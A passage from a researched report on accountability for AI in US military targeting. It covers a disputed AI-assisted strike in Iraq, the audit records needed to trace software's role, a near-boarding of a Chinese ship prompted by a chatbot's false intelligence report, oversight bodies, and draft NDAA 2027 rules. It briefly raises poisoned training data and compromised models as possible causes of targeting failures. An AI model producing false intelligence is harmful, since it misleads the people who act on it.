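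Reporters from Airwars and the British news outlet The Independent then traced the family online, interviewed Anmar and obtained the letter. They inferred from the acknowledged death and Moore's statement that al-Rawi was probably the first civilian any military had admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because Moore had described the night as a whole, not the strike on this car.

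Central Command's spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI use at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the command could not know whether this was one of the strikes Moore meant. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports a further reply that reviewers had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate.

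Airwars sees an apparent contradiction between the first two answers. Both can be true if the strike file had no place to record the use of AI, because an investigator would then find no indication of AI whether or not anyone had used it. Airwars also reports that the hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments it has read did not examine the technology used to choose the target, which supports this reading.

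The claim that nobody made an error may also be right. The Independent reports that al-Rawi had just stepped outside after hearing noise overhead, so he may have walked up to a lawful target seconds before impact. But the military has not publicly explained what it was aiming at, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Innocent and damaging explanations

A command can innocently lose track of software's part in a strike. Maven combines many feeds, and a model might have flagged one launcher while human sources supplied everything else about the site. An unnamed official said aircraft also hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared after the mission began, so some strikes may have bypassed the prepared list. Airwars traces the targeting to a unit based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, but the task force for Iraq and Syria handled the harm assessment, so the people answering reporters may never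 have had the software's logs.

The use of AI is also hard to define. Suppose a model flags a street on Monday, an analyst sends a drone there on Tuesday, and the drone's operator finds a target without AI. Labeling a strike on that target as either "AI used" or "AI not used" would be misleading.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implies US forces are not keeping a record of targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. The published figures give some support to her conclusion. Moore's "more than 85" matches the total that Central Command announced for the whole night. If both figures cover the same targets, the Al-Qaim strike was among them, and the command should have been able to work that out. If Moore had no strike-by-strike record behind her figure, she was generalizing when she credited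 the software. It is also possible that the records exist and the command chose not to search them.

Perhaps the most likely explanation is that logs existed somewhere but nothing connected them to the strike file. That would be less sinister than concealment, but the family would get the same answer.

Labelling AI output is at least feasible. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The label helps an investigator only if it stays attached when an analyst copies the product into a target folder.

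The missing record also hurts the military, which cannot refute an accusation that may be false. The magazine Prospect later wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" the use of AI targeting in the strike, although Airwars had put a question mark in its headline.

### What an audit trail would have to hold

Decision support often has several layers, such as a neural network feeding a set of fixed rules. People must be able to trace each layer as well as the combination, according to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). For a strike like the one at Al-Qaim, the record would need at least these entries:

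| Entry | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Strike identifier | Which software logs belong to this weapon and this place |
| Model and software version | Which model ran, with which settings and score threshold |
| Inputs and their dates | Whether the imagery and database entries were current |
| Original output and confidence score | What the model itself concluded |
| The screen as the operator saw it | Whether dates, warnings and alternatives were visible |
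| Time spent on the screen | Whether a real check was possible |
| Changes | Who altered a label, location or rank, and what it was before |
| Approval | Who decided, when and on what authority |

A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if testers have checked the model's scores against real results in similar conditions. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in some conditions, and Airwars lists desert terrain like that of western Iraq among them. An investigator would therefore need the model's test results for such terrain as well as its score.

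Existing log formats do not cover all this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys formats from several civilian fields and finds none that combines the context of a decision, its logic, human overrides and timing. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that many systems store enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. Investigators could confirm by replay that a model gave a certain answer to a certain image and still not know whether a better image was available or whether the model was fit for the job.

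AI agents need a longer record because they carry out chains of actions by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the tools they call, the plans they reject and how retrieved information influences them.

Limited storage is a weak reason not to keep the entries. The intelligence agency's former director said Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At a generous 100 kilobytes per entry, that is about 100 megabytes an hour, plus links to imagery that the force may already archive.

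### One missing entry

In a hypothetical case, a missile destroys a truck carrying irrigation pipes. The strike file describes the target as a mobile rocket launcher. It contains the image, the model version, the analyst's name and the commander's approval, but the system saved only the final label and overwrote the model's original output.

Three different histories would have produced this file:

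- **A model error.** The model labeled the truck a rocket launcher with a score of 0.88, and the analyst accepted the label.
- **A human error.** The model labeled it a truck, and the analyst, who knew that launchers had fired from the area, changed the label.
- **A data error.** The model returned "unidentified vehicle", and the platform filled in the description from a months-old database entry for the same spot.

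In the first case, the vendor may have to retrain the model. In the second, the unit has to examine how the analyst works, and in the third, an intelligence agency has to clean its database. Without the original output, each can plausibly blame one of the others. The analyst might remember the output, but memory is poor evidence after two years and several hundred targets.

### Why running the model again may not help

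The investigator could put the saved image through the model again only if someone had kept the old version, including its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers retrain models as conditions change, so the version in service two years later may label the truck correctly.

US purchasing rules do not clearly require a record linking each software release to its data, weights, software and settings. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found this gap by following a hypothetical targeting program through the documents that govern military software purchases, which do have strong rules on cybersecurity. Without such a record, they warn, a program office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a flaw in the code, poisoned training data or a compromised model. One author made all the judgments in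 coding the documents. The study also tested the rules only on paper, so some real programs may keep better records than the rules require.

Rerunning even the right version of a model may not reproduce its original output. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different summary. Vision models vary less, but their scores can differ slightly between chips that round numbers differently. If the threshold for nominating a target is 0.80, a truck that scores 0.801 on one machine and 0.799 on another will be nominated only on the first. Saving the output when the model produces it avoids this problem.

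Secrecy is a harder problem, because the inputs may reveal what a satellite can see or whose phone an agency has tapped. An inspector with a security clearance could examine them, but a family or a reporter could not. The military could still release less sensitive facts, such as the age of an image or whether a model processed it.

Outsiders would also need some assurance that nobody had rewritten the log. A tamper-evident log can provide this by storing with each entry a short code computed from the previous one, so that if someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the code stored with the next. This method cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start or was never made, and an independent body would need to hold a copy of the codes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between official calls for traceability and the use of such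 logs in practice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends them for drones and robots, and predicts that a common requirement will probably come only after an incident forces it.

### The duty that already existed

Six weeks before al-Rawi died, the Department of Defense issued *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction on civilian harm. It requires commanders to archive relevant data on strikes, as far as practicable, in a form that can support harm assessments. One purpose of those assessments is to document the causes of harm, however secret the operation. A command that cannot tell whether a model helped select a target will struggle to document the cause, although it could argue that a record of the model's use was not "relevant" or that keeping one was not "practicable".

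The department had planned a shared data platform to store the assessments in a standard form. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the platform was on track for first use in October 2025, but the department's components ended its funding. The published findings still do not cover software. In the department's annual report for 2025, the entries for three strikes in Yemen list intelligence, imagery and open sources but do not mention AI.

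### How far outsiders can get

Airwars had referred all three Yemen cases to the military, which accepted 153 deaths. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) reports that the military counted 80 dead at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had found at least 84, and accepted five deaths in a strike on Sanaa, where Airwars had found three or four. Outside monitors can therefore get a case opened and establish who died with some precision, largely from public posts and local contacts.

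They have much less success investigating the decision behind a strike, because they cannot compel anyone to release the file. Journalists have occasionally obtained files in bulk. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. But the assessors had never asked about software, so even those files could not show any role it had played.

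The lack of records also limits research on whether AI makes strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US operations in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. But a rise in deaths after that date could have other causes, and researchers would need strike-by-strike records to tell which strikes Maven aided. Even the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

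Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and maimed a third, Barakat, whose claim the military rejected. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so Barakat had no way to question the detection when he contested the strike.

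## The aborted Pacific interdiction and the government's own auditors

In the spring of 2026, American forces in the Middle East were preparing to board a Chinese cargo ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US officials called the operation off after finding that the claim came from a chatbot. Nobody was hurt, so no family could file a claim, and there was no bomb site for an outside monitor to examine. An inquiry would therefore be up to the government's own auditors, who can see secret records but mostly answer to the officials they audit.

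### What is known about the ship

The story comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cites four unnamed people familiar with the episode. By their account, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

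Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The incident's only link to the Pacific is the analyst's command. The senators who later asked for an inquiry said US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the report. But The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the ship was in the Middle East, which is Central Command's area. If both accounts are right, the report passed from one command to another, and the people planning the boarding may not have known how the analyst had worked.

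Neither the Department of Defense nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) adds that the senators' published material does not independently establish the failure. The public evidence therefore comes from the four sources, whose accounts seem to agree on the main points. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the news coverage that followed does not identify the chatbot or the person who first doubted the report.

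The type of error is also uncertain. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a plausible falsehood that a model invents. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* goes further, saying the chatbot made up its conclusion. But if the chatbot had access to a real manifest and real intercepts, it might instead have misread them, for example by taking an ordinary industrial valve for one used in uranium enrichment. An editor can catch an invented fact by looking for its source, but it may take a specialist in nuclear equipment to notice that a real source has been misread.

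To tell which happened, an auditor would need the analyst's question, the documents the chatbot retrieved and its original answer, which may no longer exist. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI output as a record if they rely on it for decisions or official business, but lets each agency judge when that applies. A finding that led the military to launch aircraft surely qualifies, though the analyst may not have thought so when typing the question.

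People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. In 2026, AI may have added polish. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

### What the senators asked for

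On September 19, the day after CNN published its story, *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported the senators' call for an inquiry. Targeted News Service carries a September 21 press release from Senator Jack Reed's office. Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee, intelligence committee and defense appropriations subcommittee. They addressed their joint letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies.

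According to IANS, the senators asked both men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the interdiction and the Minab strike. They also wanted the inspectors to find out whether other significant AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed, and asked for the findings to be publicized more widely. The request about other failures may prove the most useful, since CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

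The senators blamed policy as well as individual mistakes. They criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order on AI in national security, and for a department strategy that in their view treats governance as an obstacle. Hegseth released that strategy in January and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Lillis and Cohen report that the officials believe the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China. That is a serious argument for adopting the tools quickly, but it does little to justify skipping checks on a report that could itself start a conflict with China.

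The senators also wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee this, and nobody expects human analysts to be infallible. A more practical rule would require the report to disclose the chatbot's part, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's standard label does, and to cite the underlying intercepts so readers could check them. According to Schuler, different organizations currently use different systems, and there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

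In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump. Wilkinson reports that they asked for a closed-door briefing on the White House's own use of chatbots and the records it keeps. They were also in the minority and could not issue subpoenas.

### What each auditor can do

Inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records, but the law makes an exception for the Department of Defense, so a request for unrestricted access may still be needed there. If an inquiry needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other security matters, the inspector general comes under the Secretary's direction. The Secretary may then forbid the inquiry, or stop it midway, if the Secretary finds this necessary for national security. The inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary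 has another 30 to explain the decision.

A canceled boarding operation based on a secret report involves both operational plans and intelligence. When the senators asked for unrestricted access, they were in effect asking Hegseth not to use this power.

If nobody stops the inquiry, the defense inspector general can subpoena documents from companies and, unlike most inspectors general, compel testimony from people outside the government. The office could therefore demand a chatbot vendor's logs and question its engineers under oath. It does not subpoena federal employees, who are expected to cooperate as part of their jobs.

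The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence. The Pacific command belongs to the Department of Defense, so the office is less well placed to reconstruct what one analyst did, but it could examine whether the intelligence agencies need a common rule on chatbots. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) states that it shares reports and information about ongoing work on its website.

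The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the Secretary cannot order it to stop. Committees request many of its audits. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence, which might well cover the chatbot's sources. GAO recently audited this part of the military on a different subject, how civilian officials oversee the purchase of weapons for special operators. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the department accepted three GAO recommendations from that work. GAO's recommendations are not binding, so the department can also reject them.

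The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. A major weapons program cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. This requirement may not cover an office chatbot, so the director's office may never have had a reason to examine the one the analyst used.

| Auditor | Reports to | How it gets evidence | Main limit |
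|---|---|---|---|
| Defense inspector general | Secretary of Defense and Congress | Department records, plus subpoenas for outsiders' documents and testimony | The Secretary can halt an inquiry on security grounds |
| Intelligence community inspector general | Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence committees | Records of programs under the director, plus subpoenas for outsiders' documents | The director can halt an inquiry on security grounds |
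| GAO | Congress | Agency records, with the right to sue for them | It cannot sue over designated foreign intelligence activities |
| Operational test director | Secretary of Defense and Congress | Test data and records from weapons programs | It covers mainly large weapons programs |

All four can establish facts, recommend changes and pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, but none can punish an analyst or pay compensation.

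### What the public gets to read

The defense inspector general had looked into Maven before the war with Iran. A memo from the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) lists a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated the platform. The evaluation report is dated February 10, 2026, 18 days before the strike on the Minab school. It is classified, so the public cannot tell whether the inspectors had warned about old data or whether anyone acted on what they wrote.

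Secrecy is expected for Maven, but it also covers much more ordinary matters. In June the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) listed a report on Marine Corps medics' assault packs as classified, with no redacted version available. Readers could only file a freedom of information request. Congress can still receive classified reports, and they may lead to corrections inside the department, but they do little to help outsiders dispute an official account.

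A 2017 inquiry shows that the inspector general's office can publish its findings on disputed intelligence. Analysts at Central Command had complained that their superiors were distorting reports on the war against Islamic State. The inspector general did not substantiate the most serious charge but released an unclassified report, and members of Congress questioned its findings in public (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Inspector General Report*, transcript, 2017). The interdiction would be easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor could compare a single report with the material it was based on and would not have to judge the motives of a whole headquarters.

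Two current inquiries address questions close to those in this case. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) reports that three inspectors general began a comprehensive review of the war in June, three months before CNN's story. The interdiction happened during that war, so the review could plausibly cover it.

The other inquiry concerns US strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The strikes had killed nearly 200 people by May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats* (2026). The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) aims to determine whether forces followed the six-phase targeting procedure. Such an audit can reveal that somebody skipped vetting or left a file incomplete. But a force can complete all six phases while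 relying on false intelligence, and the stated objective does not include determining whether the strikes were lawful.

### Dismissals, new complaint rules and a smaller testing office

Trump dismissed the defense inspector general, Robert Storch, and several other departments' inspectors general in January 2025 (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). A federal judge later held that the dismissals were illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate anyone.

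The office continued to take on awkward cases. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether Hegseth had improperly shared sensitive information on a commercial messaging app (Shane, 2025, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth's sharing of airstrike info on Signal*). Hegseth answered in writing, and the inspectors concluded that he had violated policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign*. He kept his job, as the inspectors could investigate the Secretary and publish their findings, but any penalty was up to the President.

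In September 2025, while that inquiry was still open, Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the department handles complaints to inspectors general. He said the process had been "weaponized" and had put complainers and poor performers in charge. He promised to end anonymous complaints, repeated complaints and long investigations that stall careers. His criticism has some merit, because an officer can lose a promotion while waiting months for inspectors to dismiss a baseless accusation. But good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

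The warning matters especially for AI errors. An outsider could not have known that a chatbot wrote part of the report on the Chinese ship, so an inquiry would probably have to start with an insider. That person might have only a suspicion and no access to the logs that would prove it. Inspectors who must dismiss weak complaints quickly could easily dismiss a complaint like that.

The testing office has lost staff as well. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, among them the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganization that cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The civilian staff shrank by nearly two-thirds. Hegseth justified the cuts in a memo, writing that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed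 the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, but testing an AI system takes more effort than testing equipment that stays the same, because each new version of a model can behave differently and may need another test. In an August letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) also accuses the department of withholding the testers' reports from the public, although all of them were unclassified. If that is correct, staff shortages are only part of the problem.

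### Who can object before an operation

Auditors review events afterwards. Beforehand, the people best placed to object are inside the headquarters, where three kinds of staff do so as part of their work. Red teams argue against the prevailing view. Civilian-harm specialists tell planners who lives and works near a target and what an attack would do to them. Legal advisers judge whether an operation would be lawful. All of them advise the commander, who can overrule them.

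A lawyer would have asked what right US forces had to board a foreign merchant ship. In wartime, a navy may stop neutral ships if it has good grounds to suspect that they carry contraband for the enemy, but here the suspicion came from the report on the ship. The lawyer could therefore have given correct advice and still approved a boarding based on false information. The civilian-harm specialist could have warned about the danger to the crew.

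A red team would have had the best chance of finding the error, because it would have asked what else the cargo could be and which intercept mentioned nuclear components. But it would have had to go back to the original material, because a team that put the same question to the same chatbot might have repeated the mistake.

Research on ordinary chatbot users suggests why this job should go to someone other than the analyst. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that people spend less and less time checking a language model's answers and rely on its judgment even when they know it is wrong. Trained analysts may be more careful, but according to CNN, this one missed the error and used AI again to write the report.

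The department's 2022 civilian-harm plan was meant to strengthen internal challenge. It placed specialists in the military commands and called for measures against confirmation bias in targeting, including red teams. Much of that work has since lost support, and the inspector general recorded in May 2026 that its shared data platform had lost funding. Rose (2026), in *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, reports that lawmakers accused the administration of endangering service members and possibly breaking the law. It is unclear how many commands still have a red team for targeting.

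In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the President's orders. He has argued that excessive rules hold troops back, and that September he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Commanders still have legal advisers, but a junior lawyer who saw the dismissals may hesitate to object to an operation, particularly if the only grounds are doubts about intelligence that someone else produced.

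Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, June 1, 2026). The officials who stopped the boarding were careful, but nobody has publicly explained what made them look again. They may have been carrying out a required check, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. But if one of them simply had a doubt and followed it up, another false report could get through when nobody does.

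## The US defense bill for 2027 and the power of legislatures

The Department of Defense writes most of the rules on how its staff must check AI output, and it can change them. Congress can instead put such rules into law, usually through the National Defense Authorization Act. This annual act sets policy and authorizes spending for most defense activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In June 2026, committees in both chambers added rules on military AI to their drafts of the 2027 act. Negotiators released a combined text on December 8, but it had not become law as of December 9.

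### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department's existing rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. Its central standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who points out that this standard does not require manual control. A commander could meet it by studying a stretch of sea, concluding that only enemy warships are there, and releasing a weapon that picks its own target.

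The directive does not define "appropriate", so the department can require more judgment for a weapon used in a city than for one used at sea. The lack of a definition also gives an investigator little to measure a particular decision against.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before forces use it, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review because of an "urgent military need".

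None of this applies to most decision support systems, because the directive governs weapons. A person, at least formally, selects the target from Maven's lists, so the department can use the platform to propose a thousand targets in a day without a senior review of the software. At Minab, the Tomahawks seem to have flown where planners sent them, so a review of the missile would not have found the error in the target data.

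The directive is also only a policy, so the executive branch can change it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes its aim as faster adoption. The memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Under the 2024 defense act, the department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons. Congress therefore learns of a change but can block it only by passing a law.

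### What the 2026 act already requires

Congress has tried for several years to find out how the department applies the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the department's reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the department may attach a classified annex.

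Basumallik and colleagues note that the department need not tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than estimated, and they suggest requiring an update whenever that happens. The gap is larger for decision support. A waiver is permission to skip a review, so software that never needed the review needs no waiver, and Congress receives no waiver notice about it.

Section 1533 of the same act applies more directly to software like Maven. It requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, a threshold Maven almost certainly exceeds. However, Congress set no minimum score, and a targeting tool built for one small special operations unit could have too few users to count as major. Because the schedule is long, the department may also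 replace a model before anyone has to assess it.

### The Senate committee's clauses

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's text. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had proposed her own limits, took the expected inclusion of her language as a sign of bipartisan agreement. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft.

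The main provision, Section 1647, covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the definition requires that people be able to supervise the system, intervene in or end its use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the situation in which they are using it. Systems must also have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and staff must train to question and override the software's output.

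These requirements suit an armed drone, whose operator must be able to call off an attack after seeing children near the target. The requirements are harder to apply to a target list, which does not use force. An officer can already delete an entry, so the officer is more likely to lack time or information. The definition sets neither a minimum time per target nor a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

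The clause on records would probably do most to help settle a disputed strike. It would require systems to keep the data and logic behind the selection of a target. Such records, linked to the strike files, could have settled the question about Al-Qaim. "Logic" is easy to record when software applies a fixed rule, such as flagging any truck that stops within 200 meters of a known launch site, but a neural network has no such rule to record. The department might save the inputs and the original output, or only an explanation that another model wrote afterwards, which could be plausible but wrong. Just Security finds that the Senate proposals offer little guidance on which information people would need to reconstruct a decision.

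The Senate committee would require officials to review a system during design and again before use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth had cut by about half, would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Systems would also have to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", a phrase that leaves the acceptable error rate open. Slotkin's separate bill was more exact, because it tied an exception for autonomous weapons to proof that they made no more errors than trained humans. Early versions of Maven's software would have failed such a comparison, since they correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the U.S. Congress' *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would have required tests with a realistic civilian presence.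 Without such tests, a model can perform well on a range full of tanks and still mistake a school for a barracks in use.

An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The canceled boarding of the Chinese cargo ship was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but a chatbot that drafts an intelligence report may not count as AI used in targeting. Few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on a system. A repository based on these proposals might record a program crash but omit an analyst's belief in a false answer from a program that ran normally.

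The nuclear clause prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed to ban, so AI could still help draw up the options from which a president would choose. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee also prohibited autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and banned the use of AI to track or profile people in the United States. Slotkin's bill would have let the Secretary of Defense waive the limit on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but the committee left that waiver out. It did not address the directive's own waiver process, so lawyers could dispute whether that process would survive.

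A separate provision, Section 1653, would direct the Secretary to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. Schiff's bill went further and required a named commander to answer for each engagement or class of engagements. Investigators could find a named commander more easily, but that commander might still have had no way of knowing the data was wrong.

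### The House version

The House draft is shorter but covers more of the software discussed in the earlier cases. Section 1524 would require the department to revise its policy on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The committee's wording, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a weapon and how to use it) and recommendations to attack, and Maven does most of these jobs.

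Congress would leave the department to write the rules within a year. The new policy would have to cover human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and human intervention, and include a procedure for identifying who authorized and supervised a use of force and who could end it. How demanding the policy is would depend on the Secretary, who could meet these requirements with a few general sentences.

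| Matter | Senate committee | House |
|---|---|---|
| Target-development software | Covers AI used in targeting, but defines control mainly for systems that use force | Names planning, target development and weaponeering |
| Detailed rules | Congress writes many of them | The department writes them within a year |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | A general requirement for auditability and traceability |
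| Errors | A repository of failures and near misses | A program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

A bill combining the House's scope with the Senate's requirements would be stronger than either draft, but it still would not require an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm or a post-strike inquiry into the software's role. Just Security found neither requirement in any of the Senate proposals, which also did not address the pace of operations.

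### What happened to the provisions

The full Senate never passed its committee's draft. On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22, and negotiators then worked from that bill and the Senate committee's draft.

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, and Reed, its senior Democrat, released the negotiated text on December 8. Their announcement, from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), links to the bill but does not list the AI provisions that negotiators kept. Whether Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 survived is therefore unconfirmed, and their clauses are safest treated as proposals. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal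 Year 2027* (2026), contains a section on the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which may be a response to complaints that the department was withholding them. The bill sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

The text had not become law by December 9. Both chambers must pass it, and then the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. If the chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and the next Congress will need a new bill.

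### What legislators can demand

A legislature can also investigate a particular strike, and Congress has four main tools for this. The mildest is a public hearing, where members question officials in front of voters. Officials can decline to discuss secret matters in public, and often offer a classified briefing instead.

Members of Congress can receive classified briefings without applying for a security clearance, though their staff need one. A briefing might include the Minab target folder or a demonstration of Maven. But the department decides how much to show, and members may not know what to ask for. They are also not free to repeat what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but they can lose their committee seats or future access.

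Committees can subpoena the department, which means ordering it to provide testimony or documents, but enforcement against the executive branch is slow. If an official refuses, the Justice Department, which answers to the President, decides whether to prosecute. The alternative is a lawsuit, which can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

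A committee that wants Maven's design documents might do better to ask Palantir, because a vendor has fewer grounds for refusing. The executive branch can still intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for records of national security wiretaps. The company was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, and the court pushed the two branches to negotiate.

Congress can also withhold money until it gets an answer. In the 2026 act it held back a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the department gave the committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate committee's 2027 draft, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would cap travel spending by the Air Force Secretary's office at 85% until Congress receives an overdue strategy for nuclear missiles. Legislators could use the same method to seek the Minab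 report. Travel money is a useful target because officials feel the loss quickly and no unit goes short of ammunition. But the sum is small, so a Secretary who wants to keep a document secret may accept the cut.

None of these tools entitles victims to anything. Congress has authorized up to $3 million a year for condolence payments, but the department decides whether a family such as the al-Rawis receives one.

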